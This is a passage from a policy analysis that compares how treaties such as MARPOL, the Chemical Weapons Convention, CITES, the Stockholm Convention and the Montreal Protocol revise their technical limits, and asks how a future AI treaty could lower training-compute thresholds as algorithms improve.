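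The possibility of a later block also made a narrow victory less attractive. The Maritime Executive pointed out that states with more than half the world's tonnage could have overturned the decision by objecting afterwards. Much of that tonnage sails under the flags of a few countries whose registers are open to foreign shipowners. Liberian Registry's *Maritime Coalition Representing Half the World's Fleet Calls for Consensus* reports that in April 2026 a coalition including the three largest of these registers, those of Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, called for alternatives to the framework. The coalition also included shipping companies and other private bodies, which cannot object under MARPOL, so its size does not prove that a block would have succeeded, but it would have given supporters good reason to worry.

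The United States restated its position in a March 2026 paper, asking IMO to stop considering the framework. It insisted on explicit acceptance for any alternative, calling tacit acceptance "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue" (quoted in Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission*, 2026). It also ruled out any carbon tax, penalty or multilateral fund, so explicit acceptance alone would not have won American support.

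Nearly 100 delegations spoke about the framework at the committee's meeting that spring, and they planned to resume the adjourned session on 4 December. By then the legal doubts had grown. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that a working group in November ended without an agreed text, and that several delegations argued that mandatory payments fell outside Annex VI. On 30 November, IMO reassigned the day reserved for the vote to the committee's ordinary meeting.

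That meeting ended on 4 December with a second deferral. It produced a three-page outline and a timetable but no legal text, as The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports. Members will negotiate a new text, which they could adopt in October 2027 at the earliest. It would enter into force in 2029 and apply to ships from 2030.

*Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to vote on the grounds that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could have made it harder to agree on the guidelines and certification the rules would need. His concern is reasonable because IMO cannot enforce its own rules and relies on governments to inspect ships and impose penalties.

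The search for unity has already weakened the plan. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) found that the outline replaces the two emissions standards with one, at least at first, and leaves its level undecided. The outline also lets companies comply by investing in potentially profitable projects instead of paying into the fund.

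### Would tacit acceptance work for costly AI limits?

The Net-Zero Framework never reached the stage at which parties could object, so nobody knows whether objections would have come from 36 parties or from parties with half the world's shipping tonnage. Tacit acceptance shortens the wait after adoption, but the framework has been stalled before adoption for more than a year. An AI treaty with the same procedure could stall at the same stage if a powerful party opposed a lower training limit.

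Tacit acceptance may even make amendments harder to adopt. When an amendment needs ratification, a doubtful government can vote for it and decide later whether to be bound. Under tacit acceptance, the amendment will bind the government unless it formally objects, so it has more reason to resist early. A government that wants to punish supporters also knows when to apply pressure, since the adoption vote takes place on a set day in front of other delegations.

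The right to opt out gave the United States little reason to soften this resistance, because objecting to the framework and staying outside it would have helped very little. MARPOL's parties must not treat ships from non-parties more favourably than other ships, and a state that rejects an annex amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment. American ships would therefore still have faced the rules in many foreign ports. Foreign ships carrying American imports would have paid too, and Zaritsky and Patrick expect shipping companies to pass most of the cost on to cargo owners and consumers.

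An AI treaty could have the opposite problem, that opting out is too easy. Norway's whaling does not force other countries to hunt whales. But if the country with the leading AI companies opted out of a lower training limit, its developers could keep building models that their competitors were not allowed to build, which would give other governments a strong reason to object too. The parties could penalize opting out, perhaps by restricting sales of AI chips to any state that did so, but this would work only if that state depended on the others for its chips.

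Negotiators could instead adapt the tonnage rule so that parties with half the world's AI computing power could together block an amendment. This would ensure that no amendment took effect against the wishes of the states it affected most. But the United States probably has more than half of the world's AI chips, which would let it block any amendment alone.

The American argument about magnitude has some force despite its timing. Tacit acceptance is an established procedure after fifty years of use, but most amendments adopted this way dealt with technical matters that few parliaments would have wanted to debate. A new fund financed by compulsory payments is a different kind of change, and a government could reasonably want its legislature to approve it first. Whether silence counts as real consent to such a change is a question of legitimacy as well as law.

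But cost alone has not stopped states from using the procedure. In 2008 IMO's members used it to adopt much stricter limits on sulphur in ship fuel, which cost the industry billions of dollars a year once the main limit applied in 2020. Members broadly agreed on the change and gave shipowners more than a decade to prepare. In December 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, they adopted extensive new security rules for ships and ports, largely at the urging of the United States. Those rules took effect by tacit acceptance in July 2004, less than 19 months later.

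A lower training limit falls between these cases. It would change a number in an existing rule, as the sulphur limits did, and would not need a fund. But it could cost a few companies a lot of money and stop them from training their next models, without a decade's notice. If the treaty did not specify in advance which changes could take effect by tacit acceptance, the parties that stood to lose most could ask for explicit acceptance each time, as the United States did two days before the planned vote on the framework.

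Deferral would also do more harm under an AI treaty. When IMO postpones a decision, the existing fuel rules stay as strict as before, but a training limit would become less strict in effect throughout a two-year deferral like IMO's, and the acceptance period would begin only after that.

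## How are annexes and schedules revised?

Opponents of the Net-Zero Framework argued that it was too important for a procedure that governments mostly use for technical rules. Many treaties try to avoid that argument by putting the duty in the main articles and the technical details in an annex. A parliament that approves such a treaty accepts both the duty and that the details may later change without another ratification.

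This arrangement is easiest to defend when a change to the annex does not change the treaty's main duty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 parties, comes close to meeting this condition.

### A ban that does not depend on its lists

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry. An Annex on Chemicals sorts some of these chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 lists those with little or no use except in weapons, including sarin and ricin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with more peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses widely. The schedules determine what a party must declare to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, and what its inspectors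 check. But they "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the annex text in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules can go out of date without making any weapon legal. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Western governments knew about the Novichoks, a group of Soviet nerve agents, by the 1990s but kept them out of the negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and helping other states make the agents. When attackers used a Novichok against the former Russian agent Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, in March 2018, the chemical was not on any schedule, but using it was still illegal.

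Epibatidine, a toxin that some poison frogs carry, is a more recent example. In early 2026 Britain and four other European states concluded that someone had used it to poison the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in prison, according to the UK Government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. The version of Schedule 1 that took effect in 2020 doesn't include epibatidine, but FDD (2026), an American think tank, points out that the convention's definition of chemical weapons covers it.

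A gap in the schedules still matters because laboratories that work with an unlisted chemical generally do not have to declare it, and inspectors do not look for it during routine inspections.

### Who decides what counts as technical?

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention has separate procedures for amending the main articles and for changing the annexes. An amendment needs a special conference, at which a majority of all the parties must vote in favour and none may vote against. It takes effect after every party that voted for it has ratified it, and then also binds the parties that abstained or stayed away. The US Senate disliked that possibility, so when it approved the convention it required an American representative to attend and vote at every such conference.

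The faster procedure is for annex changes "related only to matters of an administrative or technical nature". It has five steps:

1. A party sends its proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate the consequences.
2. The Executive Council, on which 41 parties sit, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. Every party then has 90 days to object to the recommendation. If none does, the recommendation becomes the decision.
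4. If any party objects, the Conference of the States Parties decides at its next session. It seeks consensus, but two-thirds of the parties present and voting are enough.
5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies the parties, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets another period.

If no party objects, the process takes about a year. The change then binds every party, with no right to opt out. A single party can't block the change, but it can force the matter to the Conference, which meets once a year.

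The convention settles in advance some disputes about what is technical. Every change to the Annex on Chemicals goes through the faster procedure. The parties can change some other annex provisions only by full amendment. These are the rules on challenge inspections, which one party can demand of another at short notice, and parts of the annex on confidentiality. For the remaining annex provisions, the Council considers whether a change is technical. If a party objects, the Conference decides both whether the change is technical and whether to adopt it, so two-thirds of the voting parties can call a change technical even if the rest object.

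The parties had already used the faster procedure for a smaller change in 1999, before the Novichok listing that Costanzi and Koblentz describe as the first modification of the treaty. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison on Schedule 1, is useful in diagnostic tests, but the rules on transferring it were hindering that use. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's *Change to Section B of Part VI* summarises the new paragraph, which covers transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes. The paragraph took effect on 31 October 1999. In January 2000, according to the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000), several parties were still amending their own laws to match. Finland was the first to report that it had finished. Even when a change binds a state automatically under the treaty, the state may need to pass new legislation before companies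 have to follow it.

### How Novichoks got onto Schedule 1

On 16 October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Each entry describes a chemical structure with variable parts, so it covers many related chemicals, possibly including some that no one has ever made.

The Executive Council considered the proposal on 14 January 2019, the last day of its 90-day limit. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Sixty-Second Meeting of the Executive Council* (2019), the Council agreed by consensus to recommend adoption, although Russia disassociated itself from the decision.

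Britain had blamed Russia for the Salisbury attack, which Russia denied. In late November 2018 Russia had made a rival proposal with five groups of chemicals. Two covered a small part of the Western families, and a third contained one more Novichok. The fourth consisted of carbamates, a different kind of nerve agent that the United States had studied during the Cold War. The fifth contained chemicals that some published sources had described as Novichoks.

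The dispute was over how broadly to define the entries and which ones to include. Nicola Stewart, the UK's Deputy Permanent Representative, warned in a 2019 statement that Russia's narrow definitions of the first two groups could create loopholes. The OPCW's staff found that four of the five groups met the criteria for Schedule 1 but that the fifth might not. Russia refused to drop that group, according to a Canadian diplomat cited by the Arms Control Association. The Council voted the proposal down on 25 February.

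That vote exposed a gap in Article XV, which lets the Council recommend adopting or rejecting a proposal but doesn't say what happens if it agrees on neither. The OPCW secretariat treated the failed vote as a recommendation to reject and started the 90-day period for objections. The Russian Federation's *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2019) replied that the Council had only declined to recommend adoption, so it had made no recommendation and the period had not begun. Russia's argument was reasonable on the wording alone.

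The CWC Coalition's *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019) reports that on 9 April Russia objected to the Council's support for the Western proposal, and Burundi objected to the Council's rejection of the Russian one. Both proposals therefore went to the Conference. Sanders-Zakre's *Russia Challenges Changes to CWC* quotes Russia's complaint that the Western text was "clearly substandard from a scientific point of view" and that one of its chemicals was "theoretical". Britain called the objection a cynical attempt to weaken the OPCW.

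Russia then offered to merge the two proposals, but the Western sponsors insisted on separate decisions. In September Russia dropped the fifth group from its proposal. On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus, with a single strike of the gavel (CWC Coalition, *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)*, 2019). The Director-General notified the parties on 10 December, and the new entries took effect for all of them on 7 June 2020.

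The Western families took 600 days, or nearly 20 months, to go from first proposal to entry into force. They could have taken effect in October 2019 if nobody had objected, so Russia's objection delayed them by about eight months. At g = 3, a training limit would loosen by a factor of about six in 600 days.

A delay can benefit the party that causes it. Costanzi and Koblentz note that parties did not have to declare facilities they had dismantled before the new entries took effect. In April 2018, Russia had announced that it would demolish the institute where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated. There is no evidence that Russia objected to gain time for the demolition, but a government that expected a lower training limit could use a similar delay to let its developers finish a large training run.

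Russia's bargaining position was weak because the Conference could vote. In the same week, the Conference passed the OPCW's budget over Russian and Chinese opposition, by 106 votes to 19 with 17 abstentions (McLeish, *Chemical arms control and disarmament*). The Western sponsors could probably have won a vote on the Novichoks too. By contrast, the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate their export controls, requires consensus to change its control lists. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports accusations that Russia has blocked updates to those lists on its own.

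The written criteria also helped, because without them the argument over the fifth group would have been one government's assertion against another's. Even so, Costanzi and Koblentz identify another family of Novichoks, and many carbamates, that remained off the schedules.

### Endangered species, pollutants and explosives

The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention cannot opt out of a schedule change. Three other treaties with technical lists give their parties more freedom.

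CITES, the 1973 convention on international trade in endangered species, lists the species it protects in appendices. Nearly all international commercial trade in Appendix I species is banned, while Appendix II species can be traded with permits. The conference of the parties, which usually meets every two or three years, can add a species to these lists or move it between them with two-thirds of the votes cast. The change takes effect 90 days after the meeting, except for parties that enter a reservation within that time. By contrast, an amendment to the main text that lets organisations such as the European Union join took 30 years to enter into force, from 1983 to 2013.

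A reservation under CITES may have little practical effect. In 1989 the parties moved the African elephant to Appendix I, which stopped most of the legal ivory trade. Several southern African states entered reservations because they had healthy herds and wanted to sell ivory. They still had few legal buyers, because Japan and the other main importing countries had accepted the ban.

The Stockholm Convention (2001) covers persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly and build up in living things. It started with 12 chemicals, and the parties have since added more than 20 on the advice of an expert committee. The parties try to reach consensus on each listing, but if they can't, three-quarters of those present and voting can adopt it. A listing takes effect one year after the depositary sends it to the parties, and any party can opt out during that year.

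Some parties wanted more protection than an opt-out. When a state joins, it can declare that no new listing will bind it until it ratifies that listing. Australia, Canada, China, India and Russia are among those that made this declaration. Their silence counts as refusal, as every party's did under the old SOLAS rules, and the delays can be long. In 2020 India's cabinet approved ratification of the listings of five chemicals that the conference had added in 2009.

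The Stockholm Convention also protects its criteria for listing a chemical, which are in a separate annex that the parties can change only by consensus. Any change then binds every party. The Chemical Weapons Convention puts its criteria in the Annex on Chemicals, along with the schedules. Two-thirds of the voting parties could therefore rewrite the criteria by the same procedure they use to add a chemical, and then list chemicals that the old criteria would have excluded.

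The 1991 convention on marking plastic explosives, adopted after the bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, requires manufacturers to add a chemical that detectors can pick up. Its Technical Annex lists the permitted chemicals and the minimum concentration of each. A commission of 15 to 19 explosives experts proposes changes. The parties have 90 days to comment, after which the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) may formally submit the change to them. If fewer than five object within another 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days later for every party that did not object.

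If five or more parties object, the proposal goes back to the experts, and the ICAO Council can also call a conference. The threshold stays at five however many states join. With more than 150 parties, about 3% of them can block a change, compared with a third under SOLAS. A threshold this low suits rules that nobody has much reason to oppose.

| Treaty | Approval | Time to take effect | Can a party stay out? |
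|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, schedules | Council recommendation without objection, or two-thirds of the Conference if consensus fails | 180 days after notification | No |
| CITES, Appendices I and II | Two-thirds of votes cast | 90 days after the meeting | Yes, by reservation within 90 days |
| Stockholm Convention, lists of chemicals | Three-quarters of votes cast if consensus fails | One year after the depositary sends the change | Yes, and some parties must opt in |
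| Plastic explosives, Technical Annex | Fewer than five objections in 90 days | 180 days after approval | Yes, by objecting |

### Is a training limit a technical detail?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strictest procedure in the table, though its lists matter less to its main duty than those of the other treaties. Putting a Novichok on Schedule 1 brought declarations, inspections and tighter rules on production, but the convention already banned its use as a weapon. The OPCW's *Opening Remarks of the Director-General* (2019) told the Council that the Russian proposals would not significantly increase the number of inspections and that existing resources would cover any extra cost. States can more easily give up the right to opt out of a listing when it changes so little for them.

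In other treaties, the annex determines how strict the obligation is. When the International Whaling Commission set the catch limits in its schedule to zero, it turned a treaty for managing commercial whaling into a ban on it. Moving the elephant between two CITES appendices had much the same effect on the ivory trade. Neither change altered the main articles. Both involved scientific evidence, but they were not just technical changes, because governments were arguing about whether to allow commercial whaling and the ivory trade at all.

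A training-compute threshold would usually be of this kind. Suppose an article forbids parties to allow training runs above the limit in Annex A, and the annex sets that limit at 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1 would be legal. If the parties lowered the limit to 10^24 FLOP, it would be illegal, and so would many less capable models. Raising the limit to 10^28 FLOP could leave the treaty with almost nothing to forbid. A parliament that ratified the article without knowing how far the limit could move would have little idea what it had approved.

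Drafters could try to copy the Chemical Weapons Convention by putting a general ban in the articles and using a threshold only to trigger declarations and inspections. An outdated threshold would then do less harm, because a dangerous training run below it would still be illegal. But the chemical ban depends on what people intend to do with a chemical, and a company that trains a dangerous model may intend only to sell a useful product. The article would therefore have to ban models based on what they can do. Inspectors could not check that before a training run, so the treaty would still rely mostly on the threshold.

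There is still a good argument for treating some changes to the limit as technical. As algorithms improve, the same limit permits more capability, so lowering it to compensate changes the original bargain less than leaving it alone does. On this view, a change is technical if it only offsets better algorithms, and political if it lowers the limit further or raises it. The Montreal Protocol has a similar boundary. Its parties can tighten limits on substances it already controls without ratification, but adding new substances requires ratification.

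The articles could enforce such a boundary by setting the lowest and highest values the annex number may take, so that a parliament would know the range it was accepting. But a range wide enough to last would be too wide to offer much reassurance. At g = 3, where the limit has to fall by a factor of three each year, a limit that started at 10^24 and could go no lower than 10^23 would reach the bottom of its range in about two years. For the range to last ten years, it would have to let the limit fall by a factor of about 59,000.

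A cap on the rate of change would last longer. The parties might use the faster procedure to cut the limit by up to a factor of three each year, and need ratification for anything more. But estimates of g run from about 1.8 to 5.3. If g were 5.3, a limit cut at the maximum rate would still, in effect, become about three times looser in two years. If g were 1.8, the same cuts would make the limit nearly three times as strict as the one governments ratified. Whoever estimated g would therefore have power over the treaty, even if everyone considered the estimate technical.

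The definition of a training run needs the same care as the compute limit. Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^23 FLOP on pretraining and 5 × 10^23 on reinforcement learning. Under a limit of 10^24, the run is legal if only pretraining counts and illegal if both do. If the definition is in an annex, the parties could tighten the treaty by revising the definition without changing the limit. If it is in an article, changing it would require ratification, and any new limit that depended on it might have to wait as well. Under a draft article for a plastic pollution treaty in UNEP's *Adoption and Amendment of Annexes*, for example, an annex change connected to an amendment of the main text cannot take effect until the amendment does.

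## How does the Montreal Protocol tighten limits without new ratifications?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol can adopt adjustments, which are decisions that change the limits on substances the treaty already controls. Adjustments bind every party without new ratifications, as do changes to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Those schedule changes leave the ban on chemical weapons as it was, but adjustments can require much costlier changes. They have cut the permitted consumption of some widely used industrial chemicals to zero.

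The Protocol first covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Both destroy the high-altitude ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The Protocol limits how much of each group a party may produce and consume, where consumption means production plus imports minus exports. Each limit is a percentage of the party's level in a base year, which is 1986 for the original CFCs. An adjustment can therefore be as simple as replacing 50% with 15%, or the year 2000 with 1996.

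### The procedure in Article 2(9)

The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* contains the current rules. An adjustment must be based on reports from the Protocol's expert assessment panels. The secretariat sends the proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort.

The adjustment needs the support of two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries voting. If 110 developing and 40 developed countries vote, it needs 100 votes in favour, with at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from developed ones. The developing countries could supply all 100 votes, but 20 developed countries could still block it by voting against it.

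The depositary then notifies the parties, and the adjustment takes effect six months later unless the decision sets another date. It binds every party, so a government that still objects can avoid it only by leaving the Protocol. Domestic courts may still decline to enforce an adjustment, as a US court did with another kind of decision under the Protocol.

The parties appear never to have used the fallback vote. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings between 1990 and 2018, and the parties seem to have adopted all of them by consensus. The possibility of a vote may have encouraged consensus, since a government that blocks it risks losing the vote and being bound anyway. But nobody knows whether a large country would close its factories because others had outvoted it.

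Under the original 1987 version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. This favoured industrialised countries, which used most of the CFCs. *The London Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 1990) replaced the consumption test with the two separate majorities and created a fund for developing countries. China and India joined the Protocol soon afterwards.

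In an AI treaty, weighting votes by computing power would probably give the United States a veto, just as an adapted tonnage rule would. Requiring two separate majorities might not prevent vetoes either. If one group were the states with leading AI companies, and only the United States and China qualified, a majority of that group would require both, so each would have a veto.

### How the parties phased out CFCs

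The 1987 schedule froze developed countries' CFC consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. It did not require a complete phase-out.

The parties replaced this schedule in London on 29 June 1990. The Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) lists the new limits as 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997 and zero from 2000. The same decision required a review in 1992 aimed at speeding up the phase-out. In Copenhagen that year, the parties brought the phase-out forward by four years, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen at the Fourth Meeting* (1992). They allowed exceptions only for uses they agreed were essential.

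The table shows how much CFC a developed country could consume under each schedule, as a percentage of its 1986 level.

| Year | 1987 schedule | After London, 1990 | After Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 2000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The London schedule was briefly looser than the original because it dropped the 20% cut due in July 1993. In return, developed countries accepted much deeper cuts in later years.

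Developing countries had ten more years to meet the limits. According to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996), the parties adjusted the rules again in 1995 and let developing countries count those ten years from the London schedule instead of the faster Copenhagen one. This made their phase-out date 2010. A uniform rule would probably have been much harder to agree on.

The London adjustment took effect on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months after adoption. The Copenhagen adjustment took about ten months, until 22 September 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Much of the difference came from how long the depositary took to send its notice, which starts the six-month wait. The depositary sent it about four months after the Copenhagen adjustment was adopted, but only six weeks after the parties adopted the most recent adjustment in November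 2018, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). An AI treaty could avoid this delay by starting the waiting period on the day of adoption.

An adjustment takes roughly 13 to 16 months from proposal to effect, including the six months' notice before the meeting. At g = 3, a training limit would loosen by a factor of about 3.4 to 4.3 in that time. Parties to an AI treaty could offset this by adopting a schedule of future cuts, as the Montreal parties did for CFCs, instead of setting one new limit at a time.

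### What needs an amendment

An adjustment can change limits only for substances the Protocol already lists. To add a substance, the parties must adopt an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. The 1987 text was less clear because it also provided that a decision to add a substance would take effect once two-thirds of those voting accepted it. The parties deleted that sentence in the London Amendment.

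The parties used both procedures at the London meeting. The adjustment tightened limits on the CFCs and halons already listed, while the amendment added other CFCs and two solvents. The adjustment bound all parties by March 1991, but the amendment did not enter into force until August 1992, and then only for the parties that had ratified it. Later adjustments to the limits on the added substances also bind only those parties. A government can therefore keep control over those substances by not ratifying the amendment, but if it ratifies, it also accepts future changes to their limits.

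The Kigali Amendment of 2016 shows how much slower this route can be. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies adopted largely because the Protocol was phasing out CFCs and their first replacements. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, and by then their consumption was growing by 10–15% a year. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes seven years of negotiations, which ended on 15 October 2016 after an all-night session.

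The Ozone Secretariat's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* needed ratification by only 20 parties to take effect. It reached that number more than a year before 1 January 2019, the earliest permitted date, and took effect on that day. Most developed countries had to cut their consumption of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to 90% of their baseline in 2019 and must reach 15% by 2036. Developing countries have until 2045 or 2047 to make their final cuts.

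By October 2026, ten years after the Kigali Amendment was adopted, 175 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it. China and India ratified only in 2021, and the United States in 2022, according to *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026). The low ratification threshold let the amendment take effect on time without some of the largest users of HFCs.

An AI treaty could run into the same difficulty. HFCs were not on the Protocol's lists, and the Protocol's success made them more common. A limit on pretraining compute could likewise push developers towards reinforcement learning, which the parties could not control by adjusting the pretraining limit. They would need an amendment unless the treaty had defined training broadly from the start.

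The Kigali Amendment also extended the power of adjustment to the values that determine how much each HFC counts against the limits, so the parties can change them without ratification. Because some HFCs warm the climate far more than others, the Protocol counts them in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. A tonne of HFC-134a, for example, counts as 1,430 tonnes.

An AI treaty might account for algorithmic progress in a similar way. It could set its limit at 10^24 "adjusted FLOP" and multiply each training run's actual FLOP by a factor that starts at 1. If algorithms became three times as efficient, the parties would raise the factor to 3, and a run could use only about 3.3 × 10^23 actual FLOP. This would keep the permitted capability roughly constant without changing the treaty's limit. Governments might find this easier to accept than repeated cuts to the limit, but they would still have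 to agree on how much algorithms had improved.

### Why governments accepted tighter limits

Cheaper and better substitutes made each cut easier to accept. In 1987 industry had no ready replacement for many uses of CFCs and expected any replacement to be expensive. The parties began with a partial cut and moved to a full phase-out as alternatives appeared. By 2016 substitutes also existed for many, but not all, uses of HFCs.

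AI has no obvious equivalent to the substitutes for CFCs. A company that stops selling CFCs can sell another coolant, and its customers' refrigerators still work. When an AI company reaches a training limit, its best substitute for more compute is a better algorithm, but that gives it the capability the limit was meant to prevent. Specialised AI systems could replace general ones for some purposes, but companies that expect general systems to be far more valuable would still lose a lot.

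It also helped that a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and that some of them expected to profit from selling the replacements. An AI agreement would share part of this advantage, because only a few companies train the most capable models and even fewer make the chips. But as algorithms improve, more developers can afford to train a model of any given capability, so the advantage shrinks the longer a limit stays in place.

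Developing countries accepted the Protocol's limits partly because richer ones agreed to help pay for compliance. The Multilateral Fund, created by the London Amendment, covers the agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. A developing country that cannot comply because it has not received enough money or technology may notify the secretariat. The other parties then cannot use the non-compliance procedure against it until they have met to decide what to do. Developing countries can't opt out of an adjustment, but this rule gives them some protection if they can't afford to comply.

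That support has become less certain. An expert panel estimated that the fund would need $1.23–1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money. The total is little more than half the panel's lower estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat called it adequate. Developing countries may be reluctant to speed up the HFC schedule if they doubt they will receive enough money to meet the present one.

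A fund could help poorer countries join an AI agreement, perhaps by giving them access to permitted AI services. It would do less for the countries with the leading AI companies. Those countries would lose the most from a lower training limit, and they are so rich that the other parties could hardly compensate them.

The Protocol also discourages states from staying outside by banning its parties from trading controlled substances with non-parties, unless those states can show that they comply anyway. A state that has joined the Protocol but not accepted the controls on a particular substance counts as a non-party for that substance. The ban for HFCs starts in 2033, which gives the 23 parties that have not ratified the Kigali Amendment a reason to do so before then.

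AI chips are a good candidate for similar restrictions if the countries that make them join the agreement. Algorithms are harder to restrict because people can easily copy them and send them abroad. Trade limits could therefore slow a non-party's largest training runs without stopping it from getting more capability out of the chips it already had.

### Raising a limit as well as lowering it

Most adjustments have tightened the Protocol, but the parties can also use them to loosen it. In 2018 they added a few permitted uses for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* lists them: servicing existing fire-protection equipment, making rocket engines and treating burns. This was a small exception near the end of a phase-out, so it is weak evidence of how the parties would handle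 a large increase.

An AI limit might need to rise substantially if developers found reliable ways to make more capable systems safe. Companies that expected an increase might stockpile chips and push for it to come early. The Montreal Protocol largely avoided this problem because CFC producers had good reason to invest in substitutes once they knew their limit would fall to zero. If the parties to an AI treaty raised the limit too far, they could lower it again, but they could not undo what developers had learned or recover every copy of a model.

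The original Protocol let the parties cancel the 50% cut planned for 1998 only if those voting to cancel represented two-thirds of total consumption, while those voting for a further cut needed to represent only half. An AI treaty could copy this safeguard by requiring a larger majority to raise a training limit than to lower it. Governments that feared falling behind might object, since they could be unable to reverse a cut that turned out to be unnecessary. A cautious government has more to lose from an increase, however, because it can keep a stricter limit at home but cannot stop other countries from training more powerful models.

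## Who tells the parties that the rules need changing?

Governments may not notice that a technical limit is out of date, and those that benefit from it have little reason to say so. Many treaties therefore give a committee of experts the job of telling the parties when a rule needs changing. The committee usually cannot change a rule itself, so its influence depends on what the parties must do after it reports.

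### Advice under three treaties

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years and to convene expert panels at least a year before each reassessment. Three panels cover the ozone layer, the effects of ozone loss, and technology and economics. The technology panel also reports every year on matters such as which substitutes are available and what they cost.

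The parties can ignore this advice, because the Protocol permits them to adjust the limits after an assessment and does not require it. But assessments happen whether or not any government asks for one, so a party that dislikes the subject cannot keep it off the agenda for long.

The Stockholm Convention's review committee starts work when a party proposes a chemical. The committee first checks whether the chemical is toxic, lasts a long time, builds up in living things and travels far from where it was released. It then judges whether the risk justifies global action and finally compares possible controls and alternatives. If the committee rejects a proposal twice at the first stage, the party can ask the conference to overrule it.

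The conference normally follows the committee's recommendations. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) says the parties pride themselves on never having overturned one. But the committee's reviews can be very slow. It spent ten years on short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals, before it recommended listing them.

Governments can also weaken a recommendation without rejecting it. In 2025 they agreed to eliminate the pesticide chlorpyrifos and a group of paraffins, but asked for many exemptions that the committee had not thought necessary. They also reopened the committee's definition of the paraffins, and the talks continued after many delegations' experts had gone home.

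The World Health Organization's Expert Committee on Drug Dependence advises on the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, which sorts drugs into schedules with different controls. Its recommendations go to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, a body of 53 states, which can accept or reject them by simple majority but cannot substitute changes of its own. The experts therefore have a good deal of control over the content of the votes but not their timing.

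### Cannabis: advice that won by two votes

In November 2018 the WHO committee recommended removing cannabis from Schedule IV, the strictest schedule, which also includes heroin. Health Policy Watch reports that the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs postponed the vote in March 2019, partly because the United States and other members objected. The Commission voted on 2 December 2020. Its *Deletion of cannabis and cannabis resin from Schedule IV* (2020) records 27 votes in favour (including that of the United States), 25 against and one abstention. If one supporter had voted no, the vote would have been tied and the proposal would have failed.

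The change was modest. GI-TOC's *Cannabis re-classification confirmed in knife-edge vote* points out that cannabis stayed in Schedule I and so is still subject to general control as a dangerous drug. The Commission adopted none of the WHO's other cannabis recommendations that day.

The experts' advice on Schedule IV was the same in December 2020 as two years earlier, so the governments caused the delay. At g = 3, a training limit would loosen by a factor of about ten in those 25 months. The Commission still followed the advice over the opposition of 25 states, which it could not have done if it had needed consensus.

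### Chrysotile asbestos: advice that one state can block

Under the Rotterdam Convention, each government decides whether to accept imports of the hazardous chemicals on the convention's list, and exporters must follow that decision. The convention gives importing governments information on the risks. A committee of 31 experts designated by governments checks proposed chemicals against written criteria, and the conference of the parties then decides on each listing by consensus.

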